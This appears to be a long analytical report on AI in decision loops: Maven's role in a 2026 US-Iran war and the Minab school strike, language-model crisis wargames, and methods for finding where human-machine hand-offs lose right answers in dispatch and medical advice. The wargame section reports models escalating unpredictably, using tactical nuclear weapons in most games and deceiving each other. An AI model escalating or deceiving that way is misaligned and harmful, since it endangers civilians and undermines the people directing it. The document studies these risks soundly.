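The war that began between the United States and Iran in February 2026 gave Maven its largest known test. Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* (2026) reports that the US military confirmed using "a variety of advanced AI tools" to sift data. According to CSIS, Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what had been possible before. Hudson's commentary *America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), citing Reuters, says that Maven supported almost all of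 13,500 US strikes.

These numbers show how widely the US used Maven but not what it contributed to each strike. "Supported" could mean that the software found an unknown target, or that an officer looked up a well-known airfield on its map. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* makes the stronger claim that Anthropic's language model Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Even this doesn't show how many of those targets were already on a list that people had prepared.

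On 28 February, at least one US missile hit a primary school in the Iranian city of Minab. A UN mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). In July, Associated Press (2026) reported that the US government had not directly accepted blame or formally released the findings of the Pentagon's investigation. The findings were still unpublished in late October, so most of what is known about the cause comes from unnamed officials.

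Their accounts agree that the information about the target was out of date. The building had once belonged to a neighbouring military base, but was fenced off from it at some point between 2013 and 2016. The New York Times (2026) found satellite images showing new public entrances, blue and pink walls, and a painted sports field. People briefed on the preliminary findings told the newspaper that the school was still labelled as a military target in the Defense Intelligence Agency data that reached Central Command. Two sources gave Reuters (2026) a similar explanation.

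An intelligence analyst recorded the change in 2019, but in a system that wasn't connected to the main military database. The observation went almost seven years without reaching the people who chose the targets.

The evidence about AI's part in the mistake is much weaker, and the accounts differ:

- EconoTimes says that Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the school site. This could mean that the software picked it out, or that it ranked a site that people had already labelled as military.
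- 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of US press reports, says that investigators blamed excessive reliance on AI as well as poor intelligence. Some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it.
- Three sources told CNN that commanders had ignored repeated warnings to check old intelligence again, for the sake of "expediency", as The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) recounts. The warnings appeared in the Pentagon's own software for developing targets.
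- The sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people. Someone could have compared new satellite images with old ones, but it was unclear whether anyone asked for this.

Some staff could have been waiting for a warning while others ignored warnings, though the two accounts seem at odds. The software may have shown general reminders that some intelligence was old without flagging this site, or different people may have been using different programs. The system's records would settle much of this by showing who nominated the site, which warnings appeared and how long anyone spent reviewing it.

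Retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. This is plausible, but it would not show that the person had much control. A reviewer who saw an old label and no recent image had little reason to object, much like the Patriot crew, which relied on the system that had misidentified the target. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses made the same general point to Congress in September.

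Another cause involves no software. In 2025, the US government ended a programme to reduce civilian harm that called for mapping where civilians were before an attack. In *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026), current and former officials say that keeping the programme would almost certainly have reduced the number of civilians harmed over the following year. They may be right, but that doesn't show that it would have saved this school.

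It is therefore reasonable to conclude that outdated intelligence reached the strike planners and that nobody corrected it. The public evidence neither shows that AI caused the strike nor rules out that it played a part. Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Some staff had apparently assumed that AI was already doing this checking.

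### Language models in crisis games

The strategic level has no comparable operations to study, so researchers have put language models into simulated crises. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) tested five models in simulations that started with a quiet situation, an invasion or a cyberattack. In each simulation, eight copies of the same model each ran an imaginary country. On each of 14 turns, a country could choose from 27 actions, which ranged from negotiating to launching a nuclear weapon.

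All five models escalated at times, in ways that were hard to predict, and they tended to build up arms even in the quiet scenario. Nuclear attacks were rare. The least restrained model was a version of GPT-4 that its developer had not yet trained to follow instructions or behave safely, so its results are weak evidence about products people would use. The models are also several generations old.

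That design had no human players, so it couldn't show whether people would have done better. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared models with more than 100 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the US and China. The models and experts made similar choices overall, but differed on particular actions and in how aggressive they were. When a model had to simulate a discussion among advisers, the advisers agreed far too easily. Telling the model that its players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference, which is a serious problem for using a model to predict a particular leader.

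In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play rival leaders of nuclear-armed states in 21 games. Tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, appeared in about 95% of the games. Full strategic nuclear attacks were much rarer. No model gave in to its opponent, although some reduced the level of violence. The models also tried to deceive each other and reasoned about what the other side believed. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in games with no time limit but escalated sharply when it faced a deadline.

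This is good evidence that a model can reason skilfully about a crisis and still choose actions that most governments have avoided for 80 years. It is much weaker evidence about what a model would do in a real crisis. The games involved no real civilian deaths, no calls from allies and no generals who might refuse an order. A model may also treat the task as a game, or imitate the novels and strategy books in its training data, where crises tend to escalate. Human players also act recklessly in games, and Payne did not test any under the same rules for comparison.

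The set-up also differs from how a government would probably use such a model. A president is more likely to ask it for options than to let it choose one. A more realistic experiment would compare the choices of experienced officials who received a model's advice with those of officials who did not. The model might influence those choices through the options it listed, even if it recommended none of them.

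Military Strategy Magazine's *Strategy and AI, Part I* (2026), an essay by the strategic theorist M.L.R. Smith, explains why this influence matters. Earlier technologies mostly changed what armed forces could do, but AI can also affect how leaders interpret their aims, which assumptions they question and which alternatives they consider. Like Goldfarb and Lindsay, Smith expects AI to make judgement more valuable, but leaves open whether judgement will always be human. The crisis games don't settle that question either, but they suggest that skill at analysing an opponent is not enough to make a model a safe decision-maker.

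### Do limits at one level hold at the others?

Johnson argues that letting AI make only tactical decisions won't keep it away from strategy, because tactical decisions "invariably have strategic effects". The argument involves three changes in who does what.

First, junior officers take on more responsibility. General Charles Krulak used the term "strategic corporal" for a junior leader whose choices can affect a whole war. Johnson expects that such leaders will have to judge, under fire, whether a machine's output is reliable and ethical. They might change the machine's settings or ignore its output in ways that conflict with the government's aims.

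Second, senior officers may be tempted to do less of their own job. A general with live video of every unit can become a "tactical general" who directs small engagements from far away. Junior officers would then get less practice at making decisions and be poorly prepared when jamming cut the general off.

Third, the line between machine prediction and human judgment blurs because the machine affects what the person sees. A false alarm at a low level could then look like a sound basis for a strategic decision.

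Minab strongly supports the general claim, since a strike on one building led to a UN finding, hearings in Congress and new targeting procedures. It also shows that errors pass down the levels as well as up. A headquarters made the building a target based on a national agency's incorrect label, and a missile was then sent to it. A rule that confined AI to the missile would have left the label unchanged.

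But these effects can also occur without AI. In 1999, long before Maven, US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because planners had the wrong building and the databases that should have caught the mistake were out of date. The bombing caused a serious crisis with China.

AI probably adds most to the risk of hitting wrong targets by increasing the number of decisions. As an invented example, suppose 0.2% of the targets in a database are labelled wrongly and the mistakes are independent. A campaign that strikes 100 of them has an 18% chance of hitting at least one wrong target (1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰), while one that strikes 1,000 has an 86% chance. AI could cause this increase even if it were as accurate as the staff it replaces, by letting a campaign strike ten times as many targets without checking the labels any better.

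Tactical automation can also have strategic effects when it works perfectly. Ukraine wants to replace soldiers with machines because Russia has many more soldiers. If self-guided drones let Ukraine hold a front with fewer people, they change how long it can keep fighting. CSIS found that soldiers can learn to use self-guided systems in 30 minutes to a day. Such short training makes the weapons available to more units, but it leaves little time to teach the judgement that Johnson wants from junior leaders.

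The evidence for "tactical generals" is thinner. Maven gives everyone a shared live view, so a general can watch what a captain is doing, but this doesn't show that generals interfere more often. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* argues that the same information could give junior leaders more freedom. It favours *mission command*, where a senior officer states the aim and subordinates decide how to achieve it. Prussian generals developed this approach in the 19th century because battles had become too large and fast to direct from the centre. AI may remove that practical reason, so armies that want to keep mission command would have to choose it deliberately. Johnson accepts that it is still unclear how the two tendencies will interact.

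Johnson also concludes that people become more important at every level. This is true only if they have something to contribute. People seem to have been involved throughout the planning of the Minab strike, but they lacked a recent image or a connection to the 2019 note. Adding another person to approve the old label would probably not have helped.

This is a problem for the most prominent political limit so far, a reported agreement between the US and China that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026, and the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed to this limit. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said that AI should stay "always under human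 control". Voice of America (2026) reported that no written statement released after the talks contained the agreement Bessent described.

A written version would still need to specify what "involved" means, at which level and in which stage. An officer who approves a strike in 72 seconds is involved, and so is a president who orders retaliation because software has reported incoming missiles. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged such a report to be false. The warning system had mistaken sunlight on clouds for a missile. Petrov's presence mattered because he had reason to doubt the system and enough freedom to act on that doubt.

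## How can one find the stage where interface work matters most?

A better interface may help most at a stage that is neither the slowest nor the one with the most mistakes. Someone may catch an early mistake before it does harm, while a failure at one hand-off can waste good work on both sides of it. A more careful search has five steps: break the loop into decisions, mark the hand-offs, measure time and errors, replace one output at a time with a perfect one, and rank the possible fixes. The tools come from different fields, and nobody seems to have tested the whole sequence against a simpler method.

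The numbers in this dispatch room example are invented. Suppose the fire service has recordings of 1,000 calls. A panel of experienced officers agrees on which engines each call needed, given what the callers and the fire service knew at the time. The dispatchers and their two programs sent the right engines to 800 of them. The service wants to know what went wrong with the other 200, and whether new screens would help.

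### Breaking the stages into decisions

"Orient" and "Decide" are too broad to test. The US Air Force's Transformational Model divides command and control into 52 subfunctions, 13 of them in battle management. According to Brown in *Air Force plans to add 'science' to the 'art' of war*, the model is meant to find which tasks suit machines and which need people. Colonel Zall, who worked on the model, complains that when people call battle management an art, the conversation tends to end just where science could contribute.

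The first three DASH trials each tested one subfunction:

- *Perceive actionable entity* means noticing something on the battlefield that calls for action and working out what could be done about it. It starts from what Observe produces and belongs mostly to Orient.
- *Match effectors* means finding the units or weapons that could achieve a particular effect, and ranking them. An effector might be an aircraft, a missile battery or a radar jammer. This is the part of Decide that generates options and begins to check them.
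- *Generate battle courses of action* means building a full plan around a match. This also belongs to Decide, but choosing among the plans comes later.

None of the three is part of Act, and two fall within the same stage, so someone using only Boyd's four labels could not tell a poor match from a poor plan.

It also helps to write down each decision's exact inputs and outputs. The Air Force's request for proposals on matching effectors, listed on BidNet Direct, gives the inputs as the desired effects, the available effectors, the limits on operations and the uncertainties in all of these. The main output is a *partially ordered* set of matches, in which some matches beat others but some pairs have no ranking. For example, a bomber and a missile battery might both be better than a drone, but the bomber is more accurate and the battery is quicker, so neither ranks above the other. A screen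 that numbers the three options from one to three adds a ranking that the analysis never produced, and could give the officer a false belief even if the software is right.

Brown's article comes from the Air Force's public affairs staff and gives no evidence that this breakdown finds problems that another breakdown would miss. The exact number of parts probably matters little, but each part needs an output that somebody could mark as right or wrong. In the dispatch room, these outputs are the transcript with its grouped calls, the dispatcher's picture of the fire, the details the dispatcher enters for the second program, the recommended engines, the dispatcher's approval, and the alert to the crew.

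### Learning what each decision needs

*Goal-directed task analysis* identifies the information a decision requires. Mica Endsley, an engineering psychologist known for work on situation awareness, developed it from interviews with experienced operators. The interviewer asks what the operators are trying to achieve rather than how they use their current equipment. The analyst then breaks each goal into subgoals, writes the decisions under each subgoal as questions, and lists what a person must perceive, understand and predict to answer them.

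For the dispatcher, part of the result might look like this:

- *Goal*: get everyone out of the building alive.
- *Subgoal*: send enough engines without leaving other districts empty.
- *Decision*: does this fire need a second engine?
- *Perceive*: the address, the floor, and what each caller can see.
- *Understand*: whether the calls concern one fire, and whether anyone is likely to be inside.
- *Project*: whether the fire will spread before the first engine arrives.

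The analysis starts from goals, which Boyd's five elements of orientation leave out. It also lists information that no current screen shows. For example, if a dispatcher needs to know whether people are asleep upstairs, the analysis includes that even if the software has no field for it.

In interviews, experts may not mention things they do without thinking. The dispatcher who asks "Is anyone inside?" out of habit might never describe that as a decision. Watching people handle real calls can fill some of these gaps. The finished list can also be very long, with nothing to show which items matter most.

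### Marking the hand-offs

*Interdependence analysis* shows where work passes between people and machines, which a list of decisions does not. *Coactive Design* (2014), by the robotics researcher Matthew Johnson and colleagues, sets out the method. For each step, the analyst asks who could do it, how reliably, and who could help. Help may be essential or may only make the work faster or safer.

The analyst then asks what the partners need from each other. Each must be able to *see* the relevant parts of what the other knows and is doing, *predict* what the other will do next, and *direct* the other when something needs to change. Johnson's team calls these observability, predictability and directability. Here is a short version for the dispatch room:

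| Step | Who does it | Who can help | See | Predict | Direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group the calls | Program, usually right | Dispatcher, by catching mistakes | Which calls the program has joined | Which kinds of call it tends to join wrongly | Split or merge a group |
| Work out who is in danger | Dispatcher | Program, by finding building records | The record, early enough to use it | Whether the address has a record | Ask for a record |
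| Recommend engines | Program, given the dispatcher's facts | Dispatcher, whose help is essential | Program: the dispatcher's facts. Dispatcher: the facts it used | How a new fact would change the answer | Add or correct a fact |
| Approve the engines | Dispatcher | Program, by giving its reasons | The reasons and the time left | What happens when the twenty seconds run out | Change, delay or cancel the order |

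The analyst compares the last three columns with the real equipment. Suppose the form for entering details has a menu of eleven incident types but nowhere to write that people are probably asleep upstairs. The second program then can't use a fact the dispatcher already knows. The screen that shows the recommended engines doesn't list the facts behind the recommendation, so the dispatcher can't tell that this fact is missing. The analyst now has two possible problems, the *entry form* and the *recommendation screen*, but can't tell from the table how much harm either one does.

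### Measuring time and errors

The Air Force's request for proposals lists several things to measure: how many decision opportunities the team recognises or misses, how fast it decides, how many errors it makes, and how confident the operator is in the result. Missed opportunities are easy to forget because a decision log has no entry for a decision nobody knew they had to make. In the dispatch room, somebody would have to listen to the recordings to find the moments when a dispatcher should have asked about chemicals but did not.

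Timing should cover the hand-offs as well as the steps. Suppose a typical call takes 95 seconds, including 25 for the entry form. By the speed-up formula, removing the form would make the loop about 1.36 times as fast. The dispatcher spends longer, 45 seconds, working out what is burning, but most of that is necessary conversation with the caller.

Counting the errors then shows which steps go wrong most often. In *MedRoundsQA* (2026), for example, reviewers read 943 failed medical consultations by three older AI models and sorted them by type of failure. In 30%, the model never asked the few questions the reviewers thought decisive. In another 13% it gave too broad a diagnosis, and in 9% it gave no usable diagnosis.

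This is useful, but it doesn't show that better questions would have fixed 30% of the cases, because a model that asked the right question might still have misread the answer. A mistake can also be common but harmless. In the dispatch room, 400 of the 1,000 transcripts might contain an error, but the dispatcher also hears the caller and usually isn't misled.

### Replacing one output at a time

The replacement test measures how much each error matters. The analyst replays the recorded cases, swaps one output for a perfect one, leaves everything else as it was, and counts how many more cases end well:

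*gain from a step = share of cases right with that step perfect − share right now*

Machine-learning engineers use the same idea, called *ceiling analysis*, to decide which part of a program to improve next. It is harder to apply when people are involved, because they remember cases they have already handled. The fire service would need dispatchers who had not heard the calls before to work through them in a simulator, some with the present system and some with one output replaced.

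"Perfect" has to mean the best output anyone could produce *from what that step received*. If it meant the correct answer in hindsight, a perfect final approval would fix all 200 calls, because the dispatcher could overrule every earlier mistake, and the test would always identify the last step as the problem.

A perfect hand-off needs its own definition. For the entry form, an assistant could put everything the dispatcher knows into the second program in a form that it can use. For the recommendation screen, a colleague could read out the engines and the reasons, and stop the clock until the dispatcher can repeat both back. The results might look like this:

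| Output | Seconds | Calls with an error | More calls right if perfect | Type of loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript and groups | 5 | 400 | 10 | Machine wrong |
| Dispatcher's picture of the fire | 45 | 80 | 30 | Person wrong |
| Details on the entry form | 25 | 300 | 90 | Did not get across |
| Recommended engines | 1 | 50 | 20 | Machine wrong |
| Reading the recommendation screen | 10 | 90 | 70 | Did not get across |
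| Dispatcher's approval | 4 | 15 | 10 | Person wrong |
| Alert to the crew | 5 | 0 | 0 | None |

The transcript has the most errors but almost the smallest gain, while the recommendation screen has less than a quarter as many errors and seven times the gain.

The gains add up to 230, more than the 200 calls that went wrong, because 30 calls are counted twice. In those 30, the program recommended the wrong engines because the entry form left out a fact. Repairing the form would have prevented the error, and a better screen would have let the dispatcher notice the omission. Making both repairs would therefore fix 130 calls, not the 160 found by adding their separate gains.

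### Three ways to lose a right answer

The three types of loss in the table's last column need different repairs. If the *machine was wrong* although it had the facts it needed, the service needs a better program. If the *person was wrong*, they may need training, more time or a different role. If a right answer existed but *did not get across*, the problem is mainly the interface.

Cases from earlier sections show the difference. When the Patriot battery shot down the British Tornado, the machine was wrong. Before the Minab strike, an analyst had the right answer, but it did not reach the people who chose the targets.

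The *Vincennes* is harder to classify because one could call the false report of a descent either a human error or a failure of the display. The ship's displays did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so the crew had to compare successive altitude readings in their heads. To decide, researchers could use the replacement test, showing the trend plainly to other crews under the same pressure and counting how many still get it wrong.

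Having the dispatcher repeat back the recommendation serves the same purpose. A dispatcher who can state which engines were recommended and why, but wrongly rejects the recommendation, has received it and misjudged it. In the example, this happened in 10 calls, while a clearer screen would have fixed 70.

### Ranking the fixes

A perfect output is a ceiling that no real product will reach. A fix also deserves more priority if the decision comes up often and a mistake does serious harm. These can go into one estimate:

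*harm avoided per year = decisions per year × gain per decision × share of the gain the fix will achieve × harm of one wrong result*

Suppose the service takes 20,000 such calls a year. The entry form's failures mostly send one engine too many, which the fire chief scores as 1 unit of harm. The recommendation screen's failures more often leave out an engine when someone is trapped, so the chief scores them 4 on average. The chief scores transcript errors 2.

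| Fix | Gain per 1,000 calls | Share achieved | Harm score | Harm avoided per year | Cost | Harm avoided per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New recommendation screen | 70 | 50% | 4 | 2,800 | $100,000 | 28 |
| New entry form | 90 | 50% | 1 | 900 | $100,000 | 9 |
| Better transcription | 10 | 80% | 2 | 320 | $200,000 | 1.6 |

Improving the entry form would rescue more calls, but the recommendation screen should come first because its failures are worse. This order depends on the chief's scores, which are value judgements the analyst can't measure, so the analyst should check how far the scores would have to change to reverse it. The screen still comes first as long as its failures are at least 1.3 times as bad as the form's.

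The counts also have a margin of error, roughly twice the square root of the number of rescued calls, which gives 70 ± 17 for the screen and 90 ± 19 for the form. A thousand calls are therefore enough to show that both hand-offs lose more answers than the transcript does, but not to show reliably which of the two loses more.

The share that each fix will achieve is usually the least reliable number in the estimate, because nobody has built the fix yet. Testing a cheap prototype in the simulator would give a better figure than a guess, and certainly a better one than the supplier's.

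### How medical advice gets lost

Bean, Payne and colleagues made this kind of comparison with real people in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about everyday illness, including one about a student with a sudden, severe headache, and agreed on which health service each patient needed. Four other doctors listed the relevant conditions without seeing those answers.

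The researchers then recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups used a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines or trusted websites. Each person worked through up to two scenarios, chose a service on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance, and named the conditions behind the choice. Each group produced 600 answers.

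When the models received the whole scenario directly, they named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. When people used the same models, a relevant condition came up somewhere in the conversation in 65.7% of cases with GPT-4o, 67.0% with Llama 3 and 73.2% with Command R+, or about 69% on average. In people's final answers, the figure was below 34.5% for every model. Out of 100 cases, the losses were therefore roughly:

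- 5 in which the model named no relevant condition even with the whole scenario;
- 26 in which it could have named one, but did not in conversation with a person;
- at least 34 in which one came up in the conversation but was missing from the person's answer.

The last figure is a net loss, because some people may have named a condition the model never mentioned. Even so, perfecting the models' medical knowledge could have directly recovered only about 5 of the 65 lost cases. The control group did better than any group with a model. heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?* reports that 47% of the control group named a relevant condition.

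The models also rank differently on the three measures. Llama 3 scored best when tested alone, and Command R+ mentioned relevant conditions most often in conversation. But people using Command R+ named the fewest relevant conditions, and those using GPT-4o named the most. Some of these differences are small, but a hospital that chose a model by how it scored when tested alone would have had little reason to expect the best result with patients.

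### Sorting the medical losses

Neither of the two larger losses is purely a hand-off problem, though both look like one. To understand the loss of 26, Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely. In 16 of them the person's first message left out some of the necessary information, much as the dispatcher's entry form does, and in 7 of those 16 the person added symptoms later.

The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, but the other was told to lie down in a dark room. The second answer is better described as a machine error, though a test with complete, tidy scenarios was unlikely to reveal it.

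The loss of 34 is harder to divide. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of the suggestions were right. People's final lists averaged 1.33 conditions, and 38.7% of those were right, only slightly better than if they had chosen from the suggestions at random. People may have judged the suggestions poorly, or the models may have given them too little help in telling a likely condition from an unlikely one.

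To separate these explanations, researchers could run another replacement test in which people read a finished conversation ending in a short list that puts the relevant condition first and gives the reasons for it. If most people then gave the right answer, the earlier loss came mainly from how the models presented the condition. If they still chose something else, a clearer list would not be enough.

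The results for choosing a health service suggest a different priority. The models alone chose correctly in only 56.3% of cases, and people using them did so in fewer than 44.2%. The models' own mistakes therefore accounted for about 44 errors per 100 cases, and involving people added at least 12 more. The hand-offs deserved attention first for naming a condition, but for choosing a service the models needed more work than the hand-offs. A patient with bleeding around the brain needs an ambulance more than the name of the condition, so an organisation that measured only the diagnosis would have worked on the hand-offs first when improving the models was more urgent.

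### Do newer models have the same problem?

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, so the models they tested are now more than two years old. In Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself*, one of the researchers says that studies of newer versions suggest the same problems remain, but doesn't name those studies.

No one appears to have published a repeat in which ordinary people use models from late 2026. The closest attempt is a Chinese trial that compared an AI chatbot with a search engine. Its registry entry, Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, lists 6,360 participants and a completion date of July 2025, but no results seem to have been published. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) tested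 models from July 2026 with and without an instruction to ask key questions first, but it used scripted and simulated patients instead of real people.

Several newer studies do use replacement to find where models go wrong in diagnosis. *Hx2Dx* (Ravenda, Cesarini and colleagues, 2026) turned 1,000 case reports from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into simulated consultations. A model began with one sentence giving the patient's age, sex and complaint, then had up to 50 turns to question a simulated patient, who volunteered nothing, and to request test results from the original case. The same models also received each case in full.

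Every model was less accurate when it had to gather the evidence itself. Ravenda and colleagues also gave models the evidence that another model's questions had produced. When that evidence came from better questions, the weaker models closed much of the gap with the strongest. This suggests that asking questions was a bigger problem than interpreting the answers. The measured drop in accuracy may be somewhat too large, though, because some cases date back to 1992 and may have been in the training data, and a model would recognise a familiar case more easily from the full report than from one sentence.

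*CLIMB* (2026) ran a similar test, comparing GPT-5.6's questions with those from a fixed decision tree on simulated patients who had two illnesses at once. GPT-5.6 asked more questions than the tree, but each one yielded less information, and the model's evidence led to the complete diagnosis less often. The same program interpreted the evidence from both, so the difference had to come from the questions.

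Given these results, current models probably still lose information in the Observe stage. The results provide little evidence about the larger loss in Bean and colleagues' experiment, where people were shown a relevant condition but did not use it. Simulated patients are also a doubtful substitute for people. When Bean and colleagues replaced their participants with language models, the simulated users named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, almost twice the human figure. How difficult a scenario was for simulated users was also unrelated to how difficult it was for people.

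Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026), in *SymptomAI*, randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit users with real symptoms to five versions of a chatbot built on Gemini 2.0 Flash, a model from early 2025. One version let the user lead the conversation, and the other four questioned the user before listing possible diagnoses. Among people who reported a clinician's diagnosis, the versions that asked questions were about 28% more accurate on average. This is good evidence that the hand-off from person to model can improve. But the study counted a success when the right diagnosis was among the chatbot's top five, whether or not the user understood it, so it tested a repair for the loss of 26 but not for the loss of 34.

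### Why one repair changes the rest

The replacement test holds everything else constant, but people adapt. If the new entry form makes the second program right more often, dispatchers may check its recommendations less. In Rovira's battlefield experiment, people coped worse with a machine's mistakes when those mistakes were rarer. A repair can therefore fix the 90 calls it targets while dispatchers miss errors in other calls that they used to correct. Recordings of the old system can't show this effect because they were made before dispatchers had come to trust the new form.

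Repairs can also add work. A recommendation screen that explains its reasons takes longer to read, and the extra seconds may cause more recommendations to lapse during a storm. A simulator that presents one call at a time would not reveal that problem.

The result also depends on how the analyst tests the machine on its own. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) gave five models the same medical cases in two forms. The models chose the right level of care in 63.6% of cases when answering in an exam format, and in 70.1% when the cases read like ordinary patient messages. An analyst who used the exam figure would attribute more of the failure to the machine and less to the hand-offs. The test should therefore use the kind of input the machine will receive at work.

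Some decisions, such as those in a nuclear crisis, have too few past cases to replay, and experts may never agree on what the right answer was. An opponent may also start feeding false information to a display if a headquarters relies on it more after a repair. An analyst can still list what each of these decisions needs and mark the hand-offs, then use exercises to look for answers that aren't communicated successfully. The exercises can reveal a fault but can't provide a reliable estimate of how often it will matter.

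The fire service can partly address this by making one change at a time. It could install the new recommendation screen in one dispatch room, keep the old one in another, and compare them over several months, with a separate count for calls where the program was wrong. It should then repeat the replacement test before paying for the entry form, because the new screen may already be saving some of the 30 calls that either repair could have saved. The form's gain could therefore have fallen from 90 calls to as few as 60.

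## Which interface changes improve the hand-offs?

The fire service still has to decide what its new recommendation screen should show. It could add the facts behind each recommendation, the program's confidence or a written explanation. It could also make dispatchers choose engines before seeing the program's choice. Researchers have tested versions of all these ideas, but mostly on members of the public answering questions or supervising office software, not on dispatchers or soldiers.

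A good change helps people accept correct advice and reject wrong advice, but many changes only make people agree with the machine more often. If the machine is more accurate than they are, agreeing more often raises their overall accuracy even though they catch fewer of its mistakes. The most useful experiments therefore report results for correct and wrong advice separately.

### Observe to Orient: sources and uncertainty

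Adding links to sources is one of the interface changes with better results. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) gave 308 people hard factual questions along with an AI system's answers, half of which were wrong. Some answers came with an explanation (supporting details), some with links to sources, and some with both. The table shows how often participants' final answers were right.

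| Shown with the AI's answer | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Showing only sources helped whether the AI was right or wrong, whereas showing only an explanation helped when the AI was right and did harm when it was wrong. Sources also added about 11 seconds per question when the AI was right and 30 seconds when it was wrong. The increase was perhaps larger for wrong answers because people found a conflict and had to resolve it.

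Adding an explanation to the sources raises accuracy by 6.5 percentage points when the AI is right and lowers it by 8.7 when the AI is wrong, so it improves overall accuracy if the AI is right more than about 57% of the time. If accepting a wrong answer does five times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the AI must be right more than 87% of the time for the explanation to do more good than harm.

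Even with sources alone, people were wrong in more than two-thirds of the cases where the AI was wrong. One reason is that 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. On questions the AI got wrong, people were right 37.0% of the time when they opened a link and 24.2% of the time when they did not. Opening links roughly doubled the time they spent on a question. The links in this experiment mostly led to accurate, relevant pages, but *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that citations can raise trust even when they support an answer only weakly. A dispatch screen could remove the need to click by showing the caller's exact words beside the program's summary, though Kim and colleagues did not test such a display.

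Displays of uncertainty have done less well. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) asked 192 people difficult medical questions and showed them an AI model's answers, half of which were again wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information. The other three each saw one display, either a single score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or shading on the words where the model's uncertainty was highest. Accuracy was between 62% and 66% in all four groups, with no significant differences.

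The displays did change people's behavior. Shading raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%. People who saw scores for each step checked less, opening links for about 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group with no display. They may have treated the scores as a substitute for checking.

The scores came from GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, and such models are often too confident when they are wrong. Accurate scores might work better, but they are hard to produce. A model can be uncertain because it lacks knowledge or because the question is ambiguous, and *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) found that no single method reliably estimates every kind of uncertainty. The cause of the uncertainty matters to a dispatcher, who could clear up an ambiguous address by asking the caller again but might need a specialist to identify a chemical.

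### Orient to Decide: explanations and stated confidence

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people judge the prices of used cars with help from an AI system that was right 75% of the time. The system based its verdict on photographs and technical specifications. Some people also saw separate verdicts based on each source, some saw written explanations, and some saw both.

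Explanations raised acceptance of right advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. People rejected wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Overall accuracy rose, but people showed no sign of having become better at telling right advice from wrong.

Showing the separate verdicts was riskier. When the two verdicts agreed, people who saw them caught 25.0% of the AI's mistakes, compared with 37.5% for people who saw just the overall verdict. They seem to have treated agreement as confirmation, but both verdicts came from the same model, and the AI was no more accurate when they agreed. When the verdicts disagreed, seeing them made almost no difference. A screen should therefore not present two outputs of the same model as independent opinions.

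In 2021, Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's advice whether it was right or wrong. In 2023, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues offered a reason why some explanations work better. In their maze experiments, explanations reduced reliance on wrong answers when they made checking the AI's answer easier than solving the maze from scratch, which an explanation that merely sounds sensible does not do.

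This may also account for a good result from earlier research on *agent transparency*, which is how well a person can follow what an agent is doing and thinking. Gao and colleagues describe the three levels that Jessie Chen and colleagues proposed in 2014. Applied to a fire, they might look like this:

1. *Goals and actions*, or what the agent is doing: "Send Engines 4 and 7."
2. *Reasoning*, or why: "Two callers report people upstairs."
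3. *Projections*, or what it expects: "Both arrive within six minutes. The east district has no cover for forty."

Joseph Mercado and colleagues tested these levels in 2016 with people directing unmanned vehicles. An agent recommended plans for each mission, and its first choice was wrong in three out of eight missions. People made better decisions and trusted the agent more as the display showed more levels, with no increase in workload or response time. But the agent was wrong because of outside information, such as the commander's intent, which people could compare with its reasoning. People without such information might have gained much less.

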